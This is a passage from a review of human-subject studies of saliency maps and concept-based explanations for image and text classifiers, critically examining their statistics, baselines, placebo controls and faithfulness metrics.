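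The third test used kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The network often confused the two, and again half of its answers were wrong. No method helped, with scores between 0.90 and 1.00. Colin and colleagues present this as a test of whether maps help people understand a network's failures, but one pair of similar animals is limited evidence for such a general question.

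The placebo scored 0.95 on the huskies, 1.02 on the leaves and 0.94 on the foxes, so extra attention does not explain the gains. Colin and colleagues also suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the evidence for this is weak. On the huskies, the placebo group was 3 percentage points behind the baseline group, and with groups of 30, the standard error of that difference is at least 2.8 points.

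### Faithfulness scores and usefulness

Developers of saliency methods mostly compare them using automatic faithfulness metrics. Colin and colleagues computed three of these metrics for every method and dataset, including the deletion test and its reverse, which starts from a blank image and adds the most salient pixels first. None of the three predicted which methods would help people, and some methods that did well on the deletion test were among the least useful.

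They call this alarming and suggest that trying to improve faithfulness may even make explanations less useful. But with only six methods per dataset, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so the analysis could miss even a fairly strong relationship. The metrics are also noisy. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, found that researchers calculate them inconsistently and that the resulting rankings can be untrustworthy.

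Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that real methods differ in appearance and complexity as well as in faithfulness, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of faithfulness. The researchers therefore set the accuracy of the explanations directly. A simulated classifier labelled a wiggly curve "A" if it contained an added peak and "B" if it contained an added dip. Random peaks and dips of similar size hid the added one, and a heatmap marked a stretch of the curve to look at. Across four groups, the marked stretch overlapped the location of the added peak or dip by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent.

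The 200 participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the labels of 20 more. The heatmap stayed visible during the test, but it could not reveal the label because it showed only a location, and peaks and dips were equally likely at any location.

| Overlap with the true stretch | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

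Large enough differences in faithfulness do affect people's performance. Lowering the overlap from 100 to 70 per cent had a clear effect, but with about 50 people per group, the researchers could not tell whether lowering it to 85 per cent had one. Colin and colleagues had only 30 people per group, and their six methods may have differed in faithfulness by even less.

Colin and colleagues looked for other reasons why maps sometimes fail. One candidate was complexity, which they measured by how well a map compresses as a JPEG file. On one dataset the simplest maps were the most useful, but complexity did not explain why maps failed on the foxes.

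The researchers prefer the explanation that a map shows which regions the network uses but not which features it uses within them. Participants in Sixt and colleagues' study met this limit when the highlighted regions could not separate colour from shape. If this explanation is right, maps should fail when the highlighted regions of the two classes look alike. The researchers cut out the regions each method ranked highest and scored how similar they were across the two classes. The similarity was 0.24 to 0.31 for huskies and wolves, and 0.38 to 0.41 for the foxes.

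They suggest that maps may stop being useful above some level of similarity, but their own results count against a sharp cut-off. On the leaves, the regions Integrated Gradients picked out had a similarity of 0.411, higher than for any method on the foxes, yet it still helped people significantly. Another possibility is that the network's confusions between the foxes follow no rule simple enough for people to learn from 15 pictures.

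### From where to what

*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a thesis by one of the researchers behind the experiment, considers two remedies: training networks to reason more like people, and giving people more information than a saliency map contains. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) introduced a concept-based method of the same name that takes the second approach.

CRAFT collects the pictures that the network assigns to a class, cuts them into crops, and records the network's activations for each crop as a row of a matrix $A$. It then looks for two smaller matrices, with no negative entries, whose product is close to $A$:

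$$A\approx UW^{T}$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, represented as a direction in activation space, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one crop. CRAFT shows people each concept as the few crops that contain the most of it. If a concept looks like a mix of unrelated things, CRAFT can split it into sub-concepts by repeating the procedure at an earlier layer.

To measure importance, CRAFT randomly turns the concepts down by different amounts and observes the class score $Y$. The importance of concept $i$ is its total Sobol index, the share of the variance in $Y$ that remains on average when all the other concepts are held fixed:

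$$S_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid\text{all concepts except } i)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Suppose the score is $3m_1+m_2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ vary independently over the same range. The first concept then contributes nine times as much variance as the second, so their indices are 0.9 and 0.1.

Finally, CRAFT draws a separate heatmap for each concept, showing where that concept occurs in a picture. Fel and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a network labelled "shovel". An ordinary heatmap marks part of the picture but leaves the viewer puzzled. CRAFT identified dirt and ski trousers as the most influential concepts, both of which are common in pictures of people with shovels.

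Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT the same way as the saliency methods, along with ACE, an older method that finds concepts by clustering pieces of images. They also tested CRAFT with only the example crops and no heatmaps.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
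| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT came first on two of the three datasets. On the huskies, its users predicted 94 per cent of the model's answers correctly, compared with 82 per cent for GradCAM users. Users who saw only the concepts also did slightly better than GradCAM users. Discovered concepts worked much better here than in the study by Sixt and colleagues. On the leaves, CRAFT led SmoothGrad by only about one percentage point.

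The fox results count against the idea that people had failed because saliency maps do not show what the network detects. CRAFT was designed to supply that information, but its users were right only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people who had no explanation. CRAFT's concepts may have been too coarse to capture whatever the network uses to distinguish the two foxes, but the result fits equally well with there being no learnable rule.

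### Groups tested at different times

Fel and colleagues recruited three new groups per dataset, of 22 to 32 people each, for CRAFT, CRAFT without heatmaps, and ACE. They took the figures for the baseline, the placebo and the saliency methods from the earlier study. CRAFT's utility score therefore divides the accuracy of the new participants by that of participants in the earlier study.

Colin and colleagues intended the test to be reused like this, and gave each participant only one kind of display so that later researchers could add methods one at a time. Reusing the test this way works only if the new participants are similar to the earlier ones, and they may not be. The earlier study required participants to have completed 10,000 tasks on Mechanical Turk or to hold the platform's "Master" qualification, while the later one required 5,000 completed tasks. The later paper also reports 84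 participants for the huskies, although its three groups add up to 76.

If the new participants were even two points better at the task, CRAFT's lead on the leaves would disappear. A difference in ability is much less likely to explain its 12-point lead over GradCAM on the huskies. The comparison with ACE is more reliable still, because the same recruitment rules applied to both groups. CRAFT's users scored 94 per cent to ACE users' 71 on the huskies, and 86 to 79 on the leaves.

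A new baseline group would have removed most of the doubt. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method at about $50 per dataset.

### Noticing features without predicting answers

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs, shown without saliency maps. For each photograph, participants could consult 12 similar ones with the network's results. Half the participants also saw saliency maps for these examples.

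People who saw saliency maps predicted the network's answers correctly 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.1 per cent for people who didn't. The difference was just significant ($p=0.045$), but it amounts to less than one extra correct prediction per 14 photographs. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, four times wrongly, so someone who always answered "yes" would have scored 71 per cent, higher than either group.

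A high score was thus available to anyone with the right habit, which raises the question of whether the maps merely made people say "yes" more often. They do not seem to have done so. If the two halves of the sample were equal in size, the published averages imply the following:

| What the network did | Correct predictions without maps | Correct predictions with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Detected an animal that was there | about 79% | about 80% |
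| Reported an animal that was not there | about 45% | 49% |
| Missed an animal that was there | about 30% | 44% |

People with maps said "no" more often when the network missed the animal and "yes" more often when it raised a false alarm. They apparently learned something about the network's errors from the maps, though not enough to do better than chance. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that they did not design the study to compare these kinds of photograph, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the pattern.

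The maps had a much larger effect on how people described the network. When the researchers asked which features it was sensitive to, 84 per cent of the features named by people with maps were things a map can highlight, such as ears, legs or the animal's outline. The figure was 55 per cent for people without maps, who more often mentioned the background, colours or picture quality.

Alqaraawi and colleagues interpret this to mean that people learned which features matter to the network. But they had no ground truth about those features, so they could not check whether the participants were right. A heatmap cannot show that low contrast caused an error, and it may have drawn people's attention away from such causes.

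### Naming an object from its highlighted pixels

Peek-a-boom is an online game in which one player uncovers parts of a picture and another guesses what it shows. *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods* (Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2021) replaced the first player with a saliency method. About 3,200 crowdworkers first saw the 5 per cent of pixels that a method ranked highest and chose the object from a list. If they were wrong or did not know, they saw more pixels. A method did well if people could identify the object from few pixels.

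The researchers compared the resulting ranking with those from four automatic metrics, none of which reproduced it exactly. The table gives the rankings on pictures of food from the crowd and two of the metrics. Both metrics measure the network's accuracy on altered pictures.

| Method | Crowd | Keep only the top pixels | Remove the top pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 2 | 2 | 1 |
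| SmoothGrad | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Plain gradient | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Random order | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Crowd workers clearly favoured GradCAM, yet removing its top pixels reduced the network's performance less than removing random ones. The metric that keeps only the top pixels agreed best with the workers, which is unsurprising because the network then receives much the same image as they saw.

Lu and colleagues judge the automatic metrics against the crowd's ranking, which they treat as the ground truth. This is a mistake if the aim is to measure faithfulness, because the correct answer in the game was the object in the picture, regardless of the network's answer. If a network recognises wolves by the snow, a faithful map would uncover the snow first, and players couldn't name the wolf from that. Guided Backpropagation came second even though its maps hardly change when the network's weights are random.

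The game mostly measures how recognisable the uncovered parts of the image are. GradCAM uncovers connected patches, and a pizza is easier to recognise from a patch than from the same number of scattered pixels.

### Predicting well for the wrong reason

The test by Colin and colleagues avoids that fault because it scores participants against the network's own answers. If people who studied an explanation predict those answers better than a baseline group, they have learned something from it about how the network behaves, but not necessarily what the network relies on.

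Two different rules can give the same predictions on one set of pictures. Suppose a network answers "wolf" whenever it detects snow, and a participant concludes that it answers "wolf" whenever the picture is bright. Snowy pictures are usually bright, so the participant will score well but will wrongly predict "wolf" for a husky on a sunny beach. To catch the mistake, the researchers would have to anticipate that participants might confuse snow with brightness, and include bright pictures without snow or dark pictures with it.

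People can also make the same mistakes as a network without understanding why the network makes them. For example, an odd-looking kit fox may fool both. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found this kind of overlap in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, which used language models in place of human participants. The language models had to predict a text classifier's answers on a set of texts, half of which the classifier had got wrong. Even without examples or explanations, a language model predicted more than 70 per cent of the answers on several datasets. Always giving the true label would score 50 per cent, so the language model must have matched at least 40 per cent of the classifier's errors.

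A baseline group corrects for such overlap, since its members share the same mistakes. It does not correct for a leak that Poché and colleagues found when they replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1". The highest-scoring explanation was then a control they had made up, which revealed what each label meant (for example, that Class_1 was "surgeon") but nothing about how the classifier worked. Hiding explanations during the test did not help, because the language model had already inferred the labels' meanings from the examples. Colin and colleagues avoided this problem by using the real class names throughout.

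To check whether good predictors had understood the rule, Baer and colleagues asked participants after the test to describe the pattern the classifier used. In the group with fully accurate heatmaps, 23 of 51 people had predicted at least 80 per cent of the labels correctly. Only 12 of the 23 mentioned peaks or dips. Nine described something else, such as the overall trend of the curve, and two said they had found no pattern. Some of these 11 may have known the rule but struggled to put it into words, since a wiggle in an abstract curve is hard to describe. Others may have learned which highlighted shapes went with which label but drawn the wrong conclusion about why.

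## Readers who trust wrong predictions or misread correct maps

People can also fail to find an answer that is in the display, or accept a wrong answer because it came with an explanation.

### Believing an explained prediction

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, measured how often people believe a wrong prediction after seeing an explanation for it. They ran 19 studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk with 50 people each. (Sunnie Kim, the first author, is not the Been Kim of the caption experiment.)

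Two of the four explanations in the study were heatmaps. One was GradCAM, and the other came from BagNet, a network that scores small patches of a picture for each class and adds up the scores. The other two used prototypes, which are small patches of training pictures that the network treats as typical of a class. ProtoPNet finds the parts of a new picture that most resemble its prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities. ProtoTree follows a decision tree, checking at each fork whether a certain prototype is present in the picture.

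Most of the studies used photographs of 200 bird species, which few lay people can tell apart. The researchers also hid the names of the predicted classes, so participants had to judge by the explanations. In the agreement task, they saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right.

| Explanation and pictures | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
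|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| GradCAM, everyday objects | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet, everyday objects | 66.0% | 64.4% |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions in every row. When the gap between the two columns is small, an explanation is nearly useless for filtering out wrong predictions. Suppose a bird classifier is right 80 times in 100, and a user keeps only the predictions that the GradCAM maps make convincing. The user would keep about 58 correct predictions and 13 wrong ones, so 81 per cent of those kept would be correct, compared with 80 per cent if the user accepted everything. As in the caption experiment, participants' confidence ratings were no better as a filter. With GradCAM on birds, the average rating was 2.9 for correct predictions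 and 2.8 for wrong ones.

Sunnie Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already believes. But they did not measure participants' prior beliefs or include a group without explanations. They argue that such a group would have had no relevant information, since the class names were hidden. The group could not have been expected to answer accurately, but its answers would still have shown how often people say "correct" by default. If people do so two-thirds of the time without explanations, the explanations did not create the trust.

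### Choosing among four explanations

In the distinction task, participants saw four predictions for the same picture, each with its own explanation, and chose the one they thought was correct. With the two heatmap methods, they also chose the one they thought the model had made. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. These are the results for birds:

| Explanation and question | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
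|---|---|---|
| GradCAM: which class is correct? | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| GradCAM: which did the model predict? | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| BagNet: which class is correct? | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| BagNet: which did the model predict? | 50.4% | 30.0% |
| ProtoPNet: which class is correct? | 54.5% | not tested |
| ProtoTree: which class is correct? | 33.8% | not tested |

When the model was wrong, people shown GradCAM maps identified its prediction about half the time but identified the true species no more often than chance. This is a good reason not to rely on the maps to catch errors, but it does not show that the maps misrepresented the model. When a model is wrong, a faithful map should make the wrong class look well supported, and a person who trusts the map will then choose the wrong bird.

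BagNet provides the clearest case of people misreading a correct map. The network always predicts the class with the most activated heatmap, so participants only had to pick the reddest of four heatmaps to identify its prediction. They picked correctly half the time when the model was right and hardly more often than chance when it was wrong. Sunnie Kim and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps for the leading classes look alike to people. A small difference in total activation is enough to determine the network's prediction, but people cannot easily add up activation by eye.

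ProtoTree did poorly even though the researchers had simplified it so that participants had to decide only the last two forks on a path through the 511-fork tree. Participants did understand decision trees, answering 86.5 per cent of questions about a simple example correctly. A more likely problem is that people and the network disagree about which patches look alike. The correlation between their similarity ratings was only 0.06.

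### Similar pictures instead of heatmaps

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) included the comparison group that HIVE lacked. Its 320 lay participants each saw 30 pictures, either of everyday objects or of dogs, with the network's label and confidence score, and judged whether each label was right.

One group saw nothing else. Two groups also saw a heatmap, one from GradCAM and the other from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that gives the class the highest score. A fourth group saw a placebo map of the most eye-catching object. The last group saw the three training pictures of the predicted class whose activations in the network were closest to those of the new picture.

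| Shown with the label and confidence score | Everyday objects | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Placebo map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday objects, people did significantly better with the similar pictures than with GradCAM or the placebo, and neither of the real heatmaps, GradCAM and Extremal Perturbation, differed significantly from the placebo. On dogs, people did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation or the similar pictures than with the confidence score alone. A picture of a nearly identical breed can persuade someone who doesn't know dogs that a wrong label is right.

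These percentages depend heavily on the choice of pictures. The network had labelled only a third of them correctly. Another third were ordinary pictures that it had mislabelled, and the rest were adversarial pictures, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the network fail. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67 per cent, more than any of the groups that judged dogs.

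Participants were not told about this mix. Nguyen and colleagues report that people who saw explanations tended to accept more labels than people who saw only the confidence score, except for the placebo group, which rejected more. This is better evidence than HIVE's that explanations can increase trust, because it includes a comparison with people who saw no explanations.

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for the natural mix of dog pictures, without the adversarial ones. Most of the network's labels are right in that mix, and the similar pictures now ranked first, at 82.9 per cent. A rule that accepted a label if the network's confidence was at least 50 per cent scored 81.1 per cent. The ranking probably changed because of people's greater willingness to accept labels, which raises accuracy when most labels are right and lowers it when most are wrong.

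The researchers repeated the test on everyday objects with 11 machine-learning experts. The six who saw similar pictures were right 76.7 per cent of the time, and the five who saw GradCAM maps were right 68.0 per cent of the time. Nguyen and colleagues call the similar pictures "far more effective", but the GradCAM users' scores varied widely, and a t-test on the published averages and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.09. Every expert saw an explanation, so the study cannot show whether either kind helped them.

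### An explanation built from the answer

If people do no better with a saliency map, the map may lack the necessary information, or they may be unable to use it. To separate these possibilities, *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) added an "oracle" explanation, a fake saliency map drawn from the right answers instead of computed from the network.

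One network learned to detect trains and buses from correctly labelled pictures, and a second learned from pictures in which cars, vans and trucks had been mislabelled as trains or buses. Participants studied 32 examples with both networks' answers, then judged which network was more likely to be right on new pictures and which to deploy at a station. In another task, they saw a picture with a large blurred rectangle and predicted whether the blur would change the first network's answer.

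For the choice between networks, the oracle highlighted a vehicle, if there was one, when a network reported a train or bus, and some other object when the network reported neither. If the networks agreed, the oracle gave the more confident one the brighter highlight. The difference between the two maps therefore always indicated the right choice. For the blurring task, the oracle gave only a strong hint. It highlighted the vehicle when the network detected a train or bus, and showed random specks when the network detected neither, to suggest that no blur would matter.

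The researchers recruited 43 people with some machine learning experience, excluded one, and divided the other 42 among seven groups. One group saw no maps. Each of the others saw one kind of map, either with the studied examples only or with the test pictures too.

| Map | Choosing between networks | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, study only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
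| GradCAM, study only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, study only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, study and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| GradCAM, study and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, study and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

No group differed significantly from the group without maps after correction for multiple comparisons. Accuracy was 8 and 11 points higher when participants had the oracle throughout, but these differences could be due to chance (p = 0.25 and 0.17).

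The oracle serves as a positive control, like the sample known to contain lead that a chemist includes when testing for lead. If the test does not detect lead in that sample, a negative result on any other sample means little. Likewise, if an experiment detects no benefit from a map that contains the answer, its failure to detect a benefit from SmoothGrad or GradCAM is weak evidence about those methods.

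The small groups may be enough to explain the result. Each had only about six people, who together gave about 90 answers when choosing between networks. Even if those answers were independent, the study would have had a four-in-five chance of detecting a gain only if the oracle raised accuracy from 68 to about 89 per cent. Im and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect very small improvements, but it could easily have missed quite large ones too.

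Participants also seem to have had trouble interpreting the oracle. One wrote that a network "looks for long horizontal smears", mistaking the shape of the highlights for a clue to how the network worked. Accurate heatmaps did help in Baer and colleagues' experiment, which had larger groups and let people practise with feedback. People can therefore learn to use a correct map, at least for a simple task.

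Having a map at test time may also have discouraged people from comparing new pictures with similar examples, which is a sensible strategy. Seven of the 18 people who saw maps only while studying mentioned doing this, compared with one of the 18 who had maps throughout. Some of the other 17 said they simply read each map as it came.

Im and colleagues conclude that explanations helped people describe the networks more accurately, but their evidence is mixed. Five of the 12 people with the oracle noticed that one network misclassified cars as trains or buses, compared with one of the six without maps and three of the 24 with real saliency maps. In the blurring task, when the network had detected no train or bus, blurring did not change its output. Five of the six people without maps described this simple pattern, but only four of the 12 with the oracle and three of the 24 with real maps did.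 The maps seem to have drawn attention away from it.

### How the drawing style changes a judgement

Zhao and colleagues compared heatmaps, contour lines and masks in an experiment with 90 participants, each of whom saw only one type of display for 60 trials. Each trial showed nine versions of one GradCAM map, drawn with different cut-offs, and participants selected every version that captured the object well.

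Zhao and colleagues measured how well each map fitted the object by dividing the area they shared by the total area they covered. A perfect match scores 1. Participants selected more versions as this overlap increased, and the increase was steeper for contour lines (a slope of 8.5) and heatmaps (8.0) than for masks (4.4). Raising the overlap from 0.1 to 0.3 would add about 1.6 selected versions with a heatmap but only 0.9 with a mask. A mask shows faint and strong highlights in the same colour, so viewers cannot discount the faint ones.

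Participants selected an average of 3.6 of the nine versions when the map spilled over the object's edges, and 2.4 when it covered too little of the object. This greater tolerance for spillover probably favours coarse methods such as GradCAM in studies that ask people how good a map looks. The experiment did not test whether the tolerance also affects judgements about what a model relies on.

### Highlighted words

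Highlighted text allows a more direct test of misreading, because researchers can colour each word as they like. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from online reviews, with a deeper red for words that were supposedly more important to a model. Workers rated one word in each sentence for its importance to the model, from 1 to 7.

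No model was involved, and the researchers had chosen the colours at random. Long words were therefore no redder on average than short ones, so if workers gave them different ratings, the colours could not be the reason. To separate the influences, Schuff and colleagues fitted a statistical model that, in simplified form, treats each rating as a sum of curves:

$$\text{perceived importance}=f_1(\text{colour})+f_2(\text{word length})+f_3(\text{word position})+\dots+u_{\text{reader}}$$

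Each $f$ is a smooth curve estimated from the ratings, and $u_{\text{reader}}$ allows for people who give high or low ratings in general.

| Influence on the rating | F statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 728.9 | below 0.0001 |
| Colour rank within the sentence | 4.4 | below 0.0001 |
| Word length | 4.2 | below 0.0001 |
| How many sentences the worker had already seen | 2.1 | 0.0001 |
| Sentence length | 1.8 | 0.0001 |
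| How positive or negative the word was | 1.6 | 0.0065 |
| Word position | 0.0 | 0.79 |

The workers evidently relied mainly on the colours, although an F statistic measures how clearly an influence stands out from the noise, not how many points it adds to a rating. The other influences were real but much weaker, and would matter most when two words have similar colours.

Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger coloured area behind a longer word. Workers also gave higher ratings to strongly positive or negative words, probably because they mixed in their own view of what matters in a review. One worker rated a red full stop only 3 because they could not see why it would be important.

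The effect of word length appeared again in a study with 25 German speakers and in one with 60 English speakers that used real Integrated Gradients scores. Word position mattered only in the German study, where workers also rated capitalised words higher, especially those in all capitals.

Replacing the colours with a small bar for each word removed the effect of word length, because every bar had the same width. This shows that part of the problem lies in the display and can be fixed without changing the explanation method. Most of the other distortions remained. Adjusting the colours to cancel the expected errors stopped ratings from drifting during the experiment but distorted the effect of word length in a new way.

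In a follow-up with 100 crowdworkers, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) again found an effect of word length, this time in sentences from Wikipedia. It also found that the colour of one word affects how people judge the next. With random colours, a deeply coloured "New" could make "York" seem more important, because the two form a phrase. A deeply coloured neighbour outside its phrase made a word seem less important.

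These effects were also weak, with F statistics of 1.5 or less compared with 581 for colour. They were not entirely stable either. The word to the right within a phrase had no effect with random colours, but it did when Jacovi and colleagues used scores from SHAP, a method that divides the credit for an output among the words. The researchers present their results as proof that such influences exist in one common setting, not as an estimate of how large they are elsewhere.

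### Ratings of satisfaction and trust

Many researchers ask people whether they find an explanation satisfying, which avoids having to define a right answer. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, did this with 65 graduate students who had at least a year's experience in computer vision. For each of 20 small pictures of clothes, animals and vehicles, the students saw plain gradient maps from three networks.

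One network had ordinary training. Another had adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. The third had adversarial training and an added step that smooths its activations. The students rated, from 1 to 5, whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. The table combines these ratings with automatic measurements of the same types of network:

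| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial and smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency rating | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust rating | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Accuracy, clothes | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, animals and vehicles | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Faithfulness score, clothes | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness score, animals and vehicles | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The students put more trust in the networks that made about twice as many mistakes on ordinary pictures. Those networks resisted attacks much better, but the students could not see that from the maps. Faithfulness scores from a deletion test differed only slightly between the networks, and that small difference does little to explain why ratings rose by a full point. The students' comments suggest that they were judging the maps by appearance. They called the ordinary network's maps "too noisy" and praised the smoothed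 ones for clarity and matching the object.

The difference in trust between ordinary and adversarial training is large enough to take seriously. The extra 0.06 points from smoothing are much less convincing, despite a reported p-value of about 3 in 100 billion. The published statistics for the three-way comparison fit an analysis of 840 ratings, but 65 people rating 60 maps each would have produced 3,900. Bhusal and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

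Such ratings support the claim that people find the smoothed maps clearer, which matters to a designer who wants people to use a display. But nobody tested whether the students trusted correct classifications more than wrong ones, so the ratings don't justify the word "trustworthy" in the paper's title.

Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested participants and also asked them to rate their own understanding of the explanation method. The average rating after the task was 3.8, where 4 meant "good". It fell to 3.5 when participants learned their scores, and several said they had expected to do better. They still valued explanations, and on average would choose a model without them only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, or 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

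## Recognising, naming and using concepts

Designers of concept-based explanations often prefer to test them with questions that have a right answer, rather than ask people how satisfied they are. Participants pick out the picture that does not belong in a group, or match a highlighted patch to the right group of patches. But the right answers depend on how the pictures or patches are grouped, so a participant can get every question right without learning what the network relies on.

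### The odd one out

When Ghorbani and colleagues introduced ACE in 2019, they said that a concept should mean something to people, have examples that look alike, and be important to the network's prediction. They tested the first two properties with human subjects and the third by computer.

In a test of whether images of the same concept seemed alike, 30 participants saw six images at a time and picked the one they thought was conceptually different. Fifteen questions used concepts that ACE had found in Inception v3, and another 15 used hand-labelled concepts. Guessing would be right 17 per cent of the time. Participants were right 99 per cent of the time with ACE's concepts and 97 per cent with the hand-labelled ones.

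This is good evidence that ACE's groups are coherent, but the test has little to do with the network. People labelled the other concepts without using Inception v3, and participants still got 97 per cent of those questions right. Groups made from another network's activations would probably have done about as well.

In the test of meaning, 30 participants chose between four patches from one ACE concept and four random patches from the same class. They picked the ACE concept as the more meaningful 95.6 per cent of the time. They then described their choice in one word. On average, 56 per cent of participants used the most common word or a synonym, and 77 per cent of the descriptions were one of the two most common words.

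For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". These names are similar, but they lead to different predictions. If the network responds to faces, it should not respond to a person with their back to the camera. Nobody checked which name fitted the network better.

To test how important the concepts were, Ghorbani and colleagues added and removed them in 1,000 pictures. The top five concepts alone were enough to recover about 80 per cent of the network's original accuracy, and removing them made the network misclassify more than 80 per cent of the pictures it had previously got right. For basketball pictures, the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball, probably because 48 of the 50 training pictures the researchers inspected contained a jersey. No participant saw these results or had to guess them.

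### Matching and describing

The matching task of Zhang and colleagues, in which people assign a highlighted region to one of five concepts, has become a common way to test newer methods. Their results are a good reason not to treat it as a test of faithfulness. They measured faithfulness separately by rebuilding a network's activations from the concepts alone and checking how often the network then gave the same answer. Principal component analysis, the standard factorisation without the non-negativity constraint, preserved the answers best, yet people found its concepts the hardest to match. Clustering preserved the answers worst, but people mostly matched its concepts much better than those from principal component analysis.

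The published figures, if anything, understate the gap in matching. Zhang and colleagues dropped participants who scored below 20 per cent, the level expected from guessing, which left 157 or fewer. With 15 test questions, this rule would remove about 40 per cent of people who guessed every answer, and the remaining guessers would average 27 per cent. The rule therefore raises average scores most for the concepts that leave the most people guessing. Participants' confidence did not reflect the gap either. On one network, people were 78 per cent confident with both kinds of factorisation, although they matched 74 per cent of the constrained concepts correctly and only 38 per cent of the others.

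*ConEx*, a recent method, uses a language model to list visual attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears". A segmentation program finds these attributes in pictures, and the method then computes a direction in the network's activations for each one. A study with 58 participants compared its concepts with those from ACE and from MCD, another discovery method. Participants saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose the best match from five candidates of the same class. They also marked which candidates they could recognise and described those in one or two words.

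To score agreement, the researchers converted each description into a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. They wanted people to describe the same concept alike and different concepts differently. Words with opposite meanings, such as "left" and "right", can count as similar on this measure. The last two rows of the table come from a separate test without people, which revealed or masked concepts in 1,000 pictures and tracked the output of the same type of network.

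| Measure | ACE | MCD | ConEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 58.5% | 34.3% | 72.1% |
| Candidates that people recognised | 49.5% | 62.3% | 70.5% |
| Similarity of descriptions, same concept | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Similarity of descriptions, different concepts (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Revealing concepts (higher is better) | 44.9 | 48.2 | 51.2 |
| Masking concepts (lower is better) | 10.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 |

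ConEx did best throughout, which the paper takes as evidence that faithful explanations are also easier to understand. The results for the other two methods fit this view less well. MCD beat ACE at both revealing and masking, but people matched MCD's concepts far less often than ACE's.

The matching scores are also hard to interpret, because participants could choose up to three of the five candidates, or none, and the paper does not explain how answers with more than one choice were scored. If an answer counted as correct whenever it included the right candidate, someone who always picked three at random would score 60 per cent on average, slightly more than participants scored with ACE.

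ConEx also has an advantage in any naming test, because its concepts began as short phrases and the segmentation program kept only regions that fitted the phrase. The participants also rated ConEx's concept sets on ten-point scales, with averages of 8.3 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for how well they corresponded to the class. The last rating measures plausibility, so an accurate explanation of a network that relied on a spurious cue would score poorly on it.

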